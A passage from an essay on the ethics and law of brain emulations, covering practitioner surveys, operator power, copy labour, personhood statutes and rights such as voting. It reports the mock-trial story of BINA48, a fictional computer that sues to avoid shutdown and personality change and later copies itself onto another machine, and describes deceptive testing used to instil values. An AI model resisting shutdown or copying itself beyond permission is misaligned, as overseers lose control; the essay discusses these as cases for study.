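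Some people have already arranged to have their bodies or brains preserved after death in the hope of revival, a practice called biostasis. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who work in the field, conducted between April and June 2025. Of the 46 people invited, 22 replied, mostly researchers. On average, they gave a 62 percent chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025, compared with 53 percent for repair by machines that move individual atoms and 23 percent for more conventional repair of cells. Fourteen of them expected emulation to be the first method available.

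McKenzie and colleagues then asked respondents whether an ideal emulation would genuinely revive them, or someone they knew who had signed up.

| Would emulation be revival? | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect so | 13 |
| Lean towards yes | 3 |
| Unsure | 1 |
| Lean towards no | 1 |
| Mostly or fully expect not | 4 |

The sample was small and came largely from one conference and its speakers' contacts, and some respondents' careers depend on the field. The 62 percent figure therefore measures these practitioners' confidence rather than the likelihood that emulation will work. Their disagreement about revival is more informative, because even in a group this committed to preserving people, five of the 22 doubted that the person who woke would be the one who had died. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a survey of philosophers in which 40 percent said a person would die if a machine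 destroyed them and built a replica elsewhere, while 35 percent said the person would survive.

One respondent said that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, while someone with doubts would probably be unhappy to discover that she was an emulation. This is a good reason to choose enthusiasts for uploading, but it also means that an upload's contentment would not show that enthusiasts are right to believe they would survive the process.

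Preserved people could also be among the worst affected by errors. The respondents estimated how long after the heart stops at least 95 percent of synapses would become impossible to trace, even with prompt cooling. Most thought the chance of this would reach 50 percent somewhere between a few hours and a few days. Anyone who emulated a brain in that condition would have to invent most of its connections.

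McKenzie and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper by Thau, worry that whoever controls the system that runs a person's mind might not have that person's interests at heart. They note that this may be more frightening for someone who expects the emulation to be herself. It should also matter to people who don't expect that, because a stranger with their memories could suffer just as much. A customer can investigate a company before she signs, but she may be preserved for a century and wake under an operator that did not exist when she died. According to the Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework*, people must settle who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing before the technology matures.

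### At the operator's mercy

Chomanski argues that emulations would be in a bad position even if builders could prevent hidden suffering and the operator was not hostile. He starts from a definition of vulnerability by the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person, B, is vulnerable to another, A, if three things are true:

1. B lacks something that B needs in order to flourish.
2. B can get it only from A.
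3. A is free to withhold it.

Chomanski treats this as the extreme case. B is less vulnerable if several independent people can supply what B needs, if the need is less important, or if rules limit A's freedom to refuse. The dead woman's upload is very close to that extreme. She needs electricity, a body and contact with her daughter, and can get them only through her operator. Anyone with access to the computer could also alter her memories or copy her without her knowledge.

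Chomanski distinguishes an emulation's dependence from the vulnerability of adults who fall in love or board a plane. Those adults choose to be vulnerable, he argues, and they can usually survive without their friends and lovers. An emulation cannot agree to its dependence before it exists. He compares its position to that of a very small child, except that the emulation may have an adult's mind and may never grow out of its dependence.

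To find out whether this makes it wrong to create emulations, he describes a genie who makes an offer to a man called Balthasar. The genie will turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise probably never develop, into a person with a good chance of a decent life. That person will carry an indestructible implant that only Balthasar controls. By pressing a button, Balthasar will be able to change the person's mood, intelligence or character, or kill them.

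Chomanski thinks Balthasar could accept if he and everyone else always did what justice required, because nobody would ever abuse the implant. Accepting would clearly be wrong if people enjoyed one another's suffering. The implant is the same in both cases, so the difference lies in how people would use their power over the vulnerable person. Most real people fall between these extremes, and Chomanski concludes that whether we may create emulations depends largely on whether institutions can give such people selfish reasons to protect the emulations. He rejects a complete ban, which would give up the benefits and might encourage a black market, but he also rejects complete freedom for the builders.

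He doubts that licences, inspectors or ethics boards would be enough, because people with the same weaknesses would run them. He cites several studies in which child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. He is more hopeful about competition. Emulations that earned money could pay rival agencies to protect them and leave any agency that failed.

That plan works only for emulations that can leave. Linssen and Koene warn that a model that depends on one operator's specialised hardware could be difficult to move. The plan also doesn't help the emulations in most danger. Chomanski admits that an emulated cat or dog could not hire an agency, and suggests letting other people sue on its behalf. A confused or mute human emulation would need the same help.

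### The comparison with having children

Parents also create people who depend on them completely and never agreed to it, and hardly anyone thinks that this alone makes having children wrong. The fact that most children become independent can't fully explain this, because many people think it is permissible for a couple to have a child they know will be severely disabled and need care for life, provided that they arrange good care, including for the years after their own deaths. This supports Chomanski's conclusion that lifelong dependence does not by itself make creating someone wrong.

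But those parents cannot remove the disability, whereas an operator could remove some of an upload's dependence, for example by giving her control over her own body, her speed and her contact with the outside world. If he keeps that control for convenience, he is like a parent who raises a healthy child so that she can never leave home.

Parents also have less power over their children than operators have over emulations. They cannot restore an earlier version of a child who has learned to argue, and teachers, neighbours and doctors may notice if they hurt her. Chomanski adds that parents usually have a special bond with their children, which he does not expect between emulations and their makers.

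Bradley and Saad think that motives matter too. OpenMind creates Emma because she will be useful, not because it plans to love her, and it can foresee harms to her that are not mainly for her benefit. The foreseeable harm is a more serious objection than the motive. People have had children to work on the farm or inherit a throne, and some of those children had good parents. But a couple who planned to spend their daughter's first decade testing how she responded to bereavement would wrong her, even if they expected her to enjoy the rest of her life.

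### Working for the cost of a computer

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes what could happen to wages when employers can copy a worker as easily as a file. Human wages stay above the cost of food and shelter partly because it takes about twenty years to produce another worker, whereas an emulation needs only hardware and electricity. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run and can earn $10, people will profit by making more copies until the wage falls to about $1. Bradley and Saad cite Hanson and Bostrom for the prediction that wages would fall to this subsistence level.

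Employers would copy the most productive people and would choose when to copy them. In the story of Emma, which draws on Hanson's book, OpenMind finds that she is best at office work when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday, so it keeps returning her to such states. Her performance declines after about a hundred subjective years, and OpenMind rolls her back before then. It also lets her split a problem among short-lived copies that stop when they have reported their answers.

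Workers in this arrangement would not obviously be miserable. Virtual food and comfortable rooms might cost very little, so a worker on the lowest possible wage would not have to be hungry or cold. If employers merely select people who already love to work, they have not altered anyone. A surgeon who chooses to operate seventy hours a week is not a victim, and it is hard to see why a thousand copies of her would be if each wanted to operate.

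However, selection can make agreement look more meaningful than it is. If an employer starts a thousand copies and keeps only those that agree to the terms, all his workers will be willing. Starting every copy from a state saved on the first morning after a holiday has a similar effect. Each copy agrees, but none reaches the Friday evening when the original might have decided to resign.

Willing workers can also be exploited. A traveller dying of thirst will gladly pay everything he owns for a bottle of water, but the seller still takes unfair advantage of him. A copy who works because her operator will otherwise stop running her is in much the same position. Bradley and Saad argue that paying Emma the market rate would not make her employment fair, since she has no real chance to look for other work, cannot easily access her money and has not given informed consent. They compare this to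 paying slaves, which is better than not paying them but does not end the exploitation.

Whether copies selected for willingness are exploited therefore depends more on what happens to those who refuse than on how eager the copies are. If a copy can stop working and still live in reasonable comfort, her eagerness is good evidence that she accepts the arrangement. But low wages would make that hard to afford. They would also undermine Chomanski's protection agencies, because a copy who earns only enough to cover her electricity couldn't pay for protection.

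### Minds made to serve

Hanson's workers bring their willingness with them. OpenMind has to create Emma's, and Bradley and Saad use her to argue that doing so could wrong her. Alignment is the attempt to give an AI system goals that match human values, so that it does not become dangerous. OpenMind aligns Emma as follows:

1. It places her in virtual situations that set her values against human interests, sometimes after tricking her into believing that she has escaped.
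2. When she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again.
3. It causes stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it.
4. It subjects her to betrayal and bereavement to check that her new values survive.
5. It gives her an aversion to reflecting on those values.

By the end Emma holds her values deeply, and they feel like her own. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this history may wrong her: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting of her abilities, and exclusion from political decisions. They add that a mind so unlike ours might suffer harms we cannot imagine. They think their argument holds despite considerable doubt about consciousness, because even a 1 percent chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's would require OpenMind to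 justify what it does to her.

OpenMind could reply that Emma's life is good overall and that its only realistic alternative was not to create her. But we don't normally accept this kind of reasoning. Someone who helped a colleague get a pay rise isn't entitled to punch her. A pleasant life for the final Emma also can't compensate the earlier versions that OpenMind deleted.

The philosopher Steve Petersen argues more directly that it is permissible to make people who want above all to serve us. He imagines a "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes artificial people to order. Nobody forces a servant made this way to do anything, and she gets what she most wants. She also has no earlier self whose wishes anyone overrode.

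Bradley and Saad answer that Emma's case is different. Her builders cannot install her values directly, so they have to produce them through a long process that involves fear and deception and to which she has not agreed. Her later approval cannot justify what they did to obtain it. This answer is convincing about Emma, but it does not rebut Petersen's own case. If builders could one day write a love of service into a mind before it first woke, the objections from fear, deception and memory erasure would no longer apply.

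Bradley and Saad raise two further objections to that case, both from Schwitzgebel and Garza. A being that would happily sacrifice itself for something trivial lacks self-respect, and it is wrong to create someone who cannot examine her values and change them. Petersen's defenders might respond that nobody chooses their first values. Parents teach children to be kind and to work hard, partly for other people's benefit. But a decent upbringing leaves a child able to reject some of what she learned. OpenMind deliberately removes that ability, which would be wrong even if Emma never felt fear.

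The argument applies less strongly to the upload of a particular person, who wakes with values she formed over a lifetime. Her operator does not need to train her from a state like psychosis, and if he wants someone trustworthy, he can choose a trustworthy person to scan. He may still have good reason to monitor an upload who can copy herself and think a thousand times faster than the people around her. Airlines record what pilots say in the cockpit, and pilots accept this because they know about the recorder and can leave the job. An operator who told the upload what he was monitoring, and let her give up the dangerous work without losing her life, could protect the public without making her into someone who would never object.

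## What rights and legal protection an emulation would have

An operator who forced an upload to work, or deleted one for refusing, would probably break no law meant to protect the upload. No court has yet had to decide what an upload is. If a case arose today, a judge could treat the upload of a dead woman as information about her, as the operator's property, or as a person.

### Data, property or person

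The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, covers only living people, though each member state can make its own rules about the data of the dead. Britain's version also covers only the living. The woman's scan would therefore lose most of its legal protection when she died, possibly just before somebody started it. If she survived the scan, she could ask the operator to erase it, which is a sensible right over a medical record but not over a mind.

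Property law would mainly protect the operator. If a vandal wiped the disks that held an emulation, he would have to compensate the operator for the loss of a valuable worker, but he would owe the emulation nothing. The operator could also wipe the disks himself. But the law can limit what owners do with their property. A man who tortures his own dog commits a crime, and legislators could forbid cruelty to emulations in the same way without deciding whether they are persons.

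A legal person does not have to be human. On the orthodox theory, anything with legal rights or duties is a legal person, and corporations, ships and municipalities already qualify, as Liebman points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). The main alternative is the bundle theory, on which personhood is a cluster of separate rights and responsibilities, such as fundamental rights and liability for harm. Neither theory requires a biological body. The bundle theory is more useful for uploads because lawmakers could grant them some of these rights and withhold others. The law already does this with companies, which can own land but not vote, and with three-year-olds, who can inherit a house but not sell it.

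The upload might instead claim to be the woman who died, with all her old rights. A court could reject the claim even if it believed her. In 2013 an Ohio judge refused to overturn a ruling that Donald Miller was legally dead, even though Miller, who had vanished in the 1980s, was present in court. State law allowed only three years to correct such a ruling.

### Statutes that deny personhood to machines

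By June 2026, nine American states had passed or were considering laws denying AI personhood, consciousness or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Legislators drafted these laws with chatbots, rivers and animals in mind, so whether they cover an emulated human depends on the wording.

Idaho and Utah both bar artificial intelligence from legal personhood, and Idaho acted first, in 2022. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) section also excludes nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but lets existing corporations keep their personhood. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) chapter lists eleven exclusions, including weather and astronomical objects. Neither text defines artificial intelligence, so an upload's lawyer could argue that the upload's intelligence is not artificial because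 it was copied from a human brain. But both texts also exclude inanimate objects, and the computer running the upload is certainly an inanimate object. The lawyer would then have to argue that the upload is the activity in the computer rather than the computer itself. A judge might be less willing than a functionalist to accept that argument.

Idaho and Utah word their laws differently, and the difference could matter. Idaho forbids anyone to *grant* personhood. An upload who really was the dead woman could argue that she needed no grant because she had been a person since birth. Utah's law rules out that argument by forbidding courts and other public bodies to grant personhood or to "recognize" it. It also defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, and an upload has no cells by which to classify her. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, in the California Law Review,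 notes that Utah's homicide law counts an unborn child at any stage of development as a human being. Utah's definitions therefore depend on biology, and they include an embryo that has not yet formed a brain but exclude an upload that can hold a conversation.

Tennessee's law is even more restrictive for uploads. The state's House passed it by 93 votes to 2, and it became a public act in April 2026, although The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June. According to FastDemocracy (2025), a site that tracks bills, the law excludes AI, "a software program", computer hardware and any type of machine from the state code's definition of "person". The law firm Orrick adds that AI no longer counts as a "human being", a "natural person" or "life" either. FastDemocracy's summary of the enacted law mentions only "person", but that alone would exclude an upload, because she would be a software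 program, whatever else she might be.

The Regulatory Review's count includes North Dakota, but Liebman explains that the state's legislature removed the ban before passing the bill and left a general definition of "person". An Ohio bill still pending in June would bar AI systems from marrying, owning property, leading a company or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). The LessWrong post *Ohio House Bill 469* quotes in full the bill's definition of AI, which covers software or machines "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" by computational methods. A neuroscientist could object that an emulation reproduces those functions rather than merely simulating them, but few judges would decide a case on that distinction.

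The bills' sponsors mostly wanted to stop people from avoiding responsibility by blaming machines. Representative Claggett, the Ohio sponsor, told News From The States that courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma sponsor, thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The Tennessee sponsors pointed to chatbots on election ballots and AI systems appointed as chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

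These reasons don't apply well to an upload. An operator who pressured her into fraud should not escape liability by blaming her. But if she planned the fraud by herself, for her own benefit, she is responsible, and a law that gave her no obligations would leave her victims to pursue someone who may have done nothing wrong. Utah defines legal personhood to include obligations as well as rights, so denying her personhood would have this effect.

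None of the nine states' measures has an expiry date or requires a review of the science. An article in The Regulatory Review suggests that they should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or be reviewed if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Legislatures can repeal ordinary statutes at any time, so these laws are less permanent than the article implies. But repeal would need political support, and the beings with most to gain from it would have no vote. The bans in Idaho and Utah also cover animals, yet both states still punish animal cruelty. Legislators could therefore still protect an upload from her operator, provided they do so by imposing duties on the operator. The courts may also strike down Utah's law, which the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues is vague and unconstitutional. The case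 was still pending in June 2026.

### The emulated mouse and animal law

Laboratory-animal law in Europe would not protect an emulated mouse. Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 covers living non-human vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses. It protects an animal until its circulation stops permanently or its brain is destroyed, so the original mouse would lose its protection during the process that produced the emulation. The EU's 2010 directive also covers only live animals. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes even living mice if they were bred for research.

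The British and European laws would encourage experiments on the emulation. Both require researchers to use a method without live animals wherever a satisfactory one exists, and an emulated mouse would be such a method. That is a good result if the emulation feels nothing. But in the earlier example, where it had a 10 percent chance of feeling pain, real mice became the better choice once the experiments involved more than 20,000 minutes of possible pain for the emulation. A laboratory could run 20 million such minutes without applying for a licence.

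British ministers can extend the 1986 Act to more invertebrates by order, as they did for the common octopus in 1993. They could not add software that way, so Parliament would have to pass a new law. The Regulatory Review recommends Britain's Animal Sentience Committee as a model because it can advise as the science develops, without a legislature having to decide which species count. But the 2022 Act that set it up lists the animals it covers, which are vertebrates, cephalopods and decapod crustaceans such as crabs. A committee for emulations would need a wider remit, including the power to say that a particular model had become accurate enough to need protection.

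### BINA48 goes to court

Lawyers argued a mock case of this kind in September 2003 at the International Bar Association's conference in San Francisco. The plaintiff was BINA48, a fictional computer that answered customers' phone calls for the fictional Exabit Corporation. In *Plaintiff's Brief* (Rothblatt, 2006), BINA48 first sent an email asking for a lawyer because Exabit planned to disconnect it and change its personality. It wrote, "I have the mind of a human but I have no biological body." It did not seem to miss having one, and reported wonderful sensations from travelling around the web.

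BINA48's side claimed battery, intentional infliction of emotional distress and, as an alternative, cruelty to animals. It asked the court for an injunction to stop the shutdown. It argued that the harm was imminent, that money could not make up for lost awareness, and that delay would do Exabit little harm because BINA48 was still doing its job. In the British Law Gazette's simpler account of the central arguments, a lawyer for the computer said that a machine intelligent enough to show initiative deserves rights, and a lawyer for the company said that a computer can only simulate feelings.

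The audience, acting as the jury, voted for the injunction. The judge, Joseph McMenamin, overruled them because he thought BINA48 had no standing, meaning no right to bring a case. In his ruling, which Natale (2007) quotes, he said the legislature had not created such a right and doubted that a court could do so by itself. But he ordered Exabit to leave the computer on until a higher court had heard an appeal.

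A mock trial at a conference is weak evidence of what real judges would decide, and lawyers who choose to attend a session on conscious computers are not a typical jury. McMenamin's reason for refusing is realistic, though. Liebman reports that courts have repeatedly told advocates for animals to take their claims to legislatures, and he thinks judges should stop deferring because legislators have handled the question so poorly. The temporary order is the part most worth copying, because leaving a machine on for a few months uses some electricity, while deleting an only copy is irreversible.

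Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur, argued for BINA48 in a sequel in 2005. In the story, BINA48 had by then lost all its appeals in California and moved itself to a second Exabit computer in Florida. Rothblatt now relied on the Thirteenth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, which abolished slavery and guaranteed everyone equal protection of the law. In her book *Virtually Human* (2014), she argued that digital copies of particular people, which she calls mindclones, should be able to become citizens. Citizenship would give an upload almost every right at once, including the vote. The case for some of these rights is far stronger than for others, and some would burden other people far more.

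### Protection from the operator

A right not to be tortured has the strongest case for coming first. It is based on the interest in avoiding suffering, which an emulated mouse and an emulated person would share if both could feel. It would place little burden on other people, since hardly anyone gains from torturing an upload except someone who enjoys it or wants to study pain. The main burden would be inspection, which would require access to the running model because a cruel operator could prevent the upload from communicating by text.

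A right not to be deleted protects the upload's interest in her future, and the operator can satisfy it by keeping her file in storage. The cost rises with the number of copies, and would become serious if every temporary copy made for a small task, such as sorting letters, had to be stored forever. Lawmakers could grant the right only to copies that have lived apart from the others for a few days.

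Storage does nothing for someone who wants to finish her book, so an upload also has an interest in running. This right is much more expensive. At the dollar an hour used in the earlier wage example, a year costs $8,760, and she may live for centuries. Many American states make cemeteries pay part of the price of each grave into a fund for its upkeep. An operator could do the same before he started an upload. If the fund earned 3 percent a year above inflation, he would need to pay in:

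$8,760 ÷ 0.03 = $292,000

That would protect her if he went bankrupt and make operators think before starting anyone. But money does not create energy in a shortage, and Shulman and Bostrom argue that humans could then lose out. They suppose that the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. One person's share would therefore support 120 uploads, which they consider a powerful argument for favouring the uploads. The argument overlooks that uploads can wait out the shortage on a disk, though the pause may harm them, while a human without food and heat dies. This is a reason to make the right not to be deleted nearly absolute but allow the right to keep running to be overridden in an emergency.

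An upload's claim to a body or a tolerable environment comes from its interest in staying sane. The law could turn the needs described earlier into minimum conditions, much as it sets minimum sizes for animal cages and prison cells. Meeting these conditions would use computing power that could otherwise run more uploads. An operator with a fixed budget might have to run 50 people in decent conditions instead of 100 in bad ones, but this would not wrong the 50 who were never started.

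Privacy of mind is harder to protect. A living woman can hate her employer and plan to leave him without his knowing. Her upload couldn't keep such things secret from an operator who could read its thoughts. But records of those thoughts might be the only evidence that the upload was in pain or planning to hurt somebody. Hospitals handle a smaller version of this problem with monitors that raise an alarm when a patient's heart falters but don't record what he is thinking. Software could watch an upload for signs of distress in the same way, and the law could require the police to get a warrant to look further. Little would be lost by granting this right before researchers can interpret patterns of neural spikes in general, so this is a good time to establish it.

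An upload's right to leave her operator would make many of her other rights easier to enforce, because the operator would have a reason to treat her well. If she left, the operator would lose its investment, as an employer does when someone it has trained resigns. The operator would also have to store her in a format that another company could run. In the BINA48 story, the computer left by copying itself onto a machine that belonged to Exabit and displacing the software there. A right to leave should not cover taking over someone else's machine. The right is of little use to an upload unless another operator is willing, or obliged, to take her in.

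### Who votes and who owns the house

In his review of Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books, Searle raised a problem that he thought Kurzweil had not faced. If Searle made a thousand or a million copies of himself, he asked, "Who gets to vote?" and "Who owns my house?" He also asked who his spouse would be married to and whose driving licence it would be.

The licence is the easiest case, because it certifies a skill that copying preserves. Each copy could take the test, and would need to if her robot body had different arms. A marriage depends on the husband's consent, and he agreed to marry one woman, so copying her cannot commit him to a thousand. Copying her does not produce another house. Nor does it multiply her debts, which Searle leaves out, so a thousand copies would not each owe the whole mortgage.

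Owning property would let an upload pay for her own running and so depend on nobody. Letting her keep what she earns after she starts is fairly simple and takes nothing from anyone else. Returning her old house is harder, because her daughter may have inherited it and moved in by the time she wakes. If uploads could reclaim their estates, no heir could safely spend an inheritance, and uploads of the dead might gradually come to own most of the land. It would be better for a person to set aside part of her money before the scan, in a fund for her upload. Where the law forbids an upload to own anything, a company could hold the money for her. Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho's ban is already hard to reconcile with corporate law, because an AI system might operate a corporation, and a corporation is a legal person.

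Of all these rights, the vote is the hardest to reconcile with copying. Uploads would have a strong interest in voting, since without it they would live under laws made by people with no need to please them, as the personhood statutes illustrate. But each new vote makes everyone else's count for slightly less, and uploads could multiply very quickly. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could match several centuries of human population growth within a fraction of one lifetime, and that their combined claims to resources and influence would grow with their numbers. Votes are the most obvious form of influence, so the argument applies to them too.

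Imagine a state election in which the woman's candidate is 50,000 votes behind. If making a copy takes an hour, and each copy then makes another, one upload becomes 65,536 in sixteen hours. She needs only 50,001 extra votes. At a dollar an hour for each copy, with an hour to vote:

50,001 copies × 1 hour × $1 = $50,001

A rule that voters must have lived in the state for 30 days would raise the cost:

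50,001 copies × 720 hours × $1 = about $36 million

A rich donor could still afford that. Campaigns already spend such sums on advertising, but an advertisement has to persuade somebody.

Making copies wait 18 years to vote, as children do, would help only if the wait were measured in calendar time. A copy running a thousand times faster than a brain would experience 18 years in less than a week. Even a wait in calendar time would only postpone the problem, since a faction could make copies for an election two decades away. Having children is also a poor way to gain votes, because they are expensive to raise and often vote against their parents.

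Another solution is to give all the copies of one person a single vote between them. This would stop people from gaining votes by copying themselves, and it would be fair on the first day, when the copies would all vote the same way. After thirty years they might agree no more than sisters do, yet if there were fifty thousand of them, each would still have only a fifty-thousandth of a vote. A better rule would give a full vote to each copy made with the state's permission. The state could permit only as many copies as it could absorb as new adult citizens, give those copies full rights, and heavily penalise anyone who made copies without permission. Unauthorised copies would still be protected from torture and deletion, because the offence was not theirs, but they would have to wait for the vote.

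Limiting how often an emulation may copy itself restricts reproduction, which liberal societies are rightly reluctant to do. But our permissive rules about having children developed when pregnancy and childhood limited how fast people could multiply. An emulation that could make 50,000 adult copies of itself overnight would have a power no parent has ever had.

### Minds that would want to govern themselves

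Nearly all these rights are parts of self-determination, which a faithful upload of a human adult should have because she has an adult's judgement and aims. We let living adults make bad decisions about their work, homes and bodies because the lives are theirs, and if she has the same mind, she has the same claim. Her dependence on a machine does not weaken that claim. A patient on a ventilator also depends on a machine, but he keeps the right to dismiss his lawyer and to vote against the government that pays for his care.

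The argument against creating uploads accepts that they should be allowed to leave, own things and eventually vote. It concludes that a society unwilling to allow this can avoid wronging uploads by not creating any. Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be a disaster for humanity. They therefore recommend planning in advance what kinds of digital minds to create, as well as reforming our institutions.

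Builders cannot avoid the choice by making an upload who doesn't want freedom. A copy of a human adult would want to run her own life because the original did, and an operator should refuse to make the kind of edit that would remove that wish. An emulated mouse would have a strong claim not to suffer but no interest in voting. A society that could guarantee and enforce only the protections we already give animals might therefore be ready to emulate mice but far from ready to emulate people.

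The argument for abstaining is weaker for people who have already paid to have their brains preserved. If an upload would be a new person, leaving their brains in storage wrongs nobody, except perhaps by breaking a contract. If it would be the same person, refusing to start her means withholding treatment from a patient, and unsettled questions about her legal rights, such as whether she may vote, are a poor reason for that. The identity question doesn't affect whether the upload could suffer, but it matters a great deal here. While that question remains open, delay has a real advantage over both starting her and giving up on her, because a well-preserved brain can be kept until laws are passed, whereas an upload who is already awake and in somebody's power needs protection immediately.
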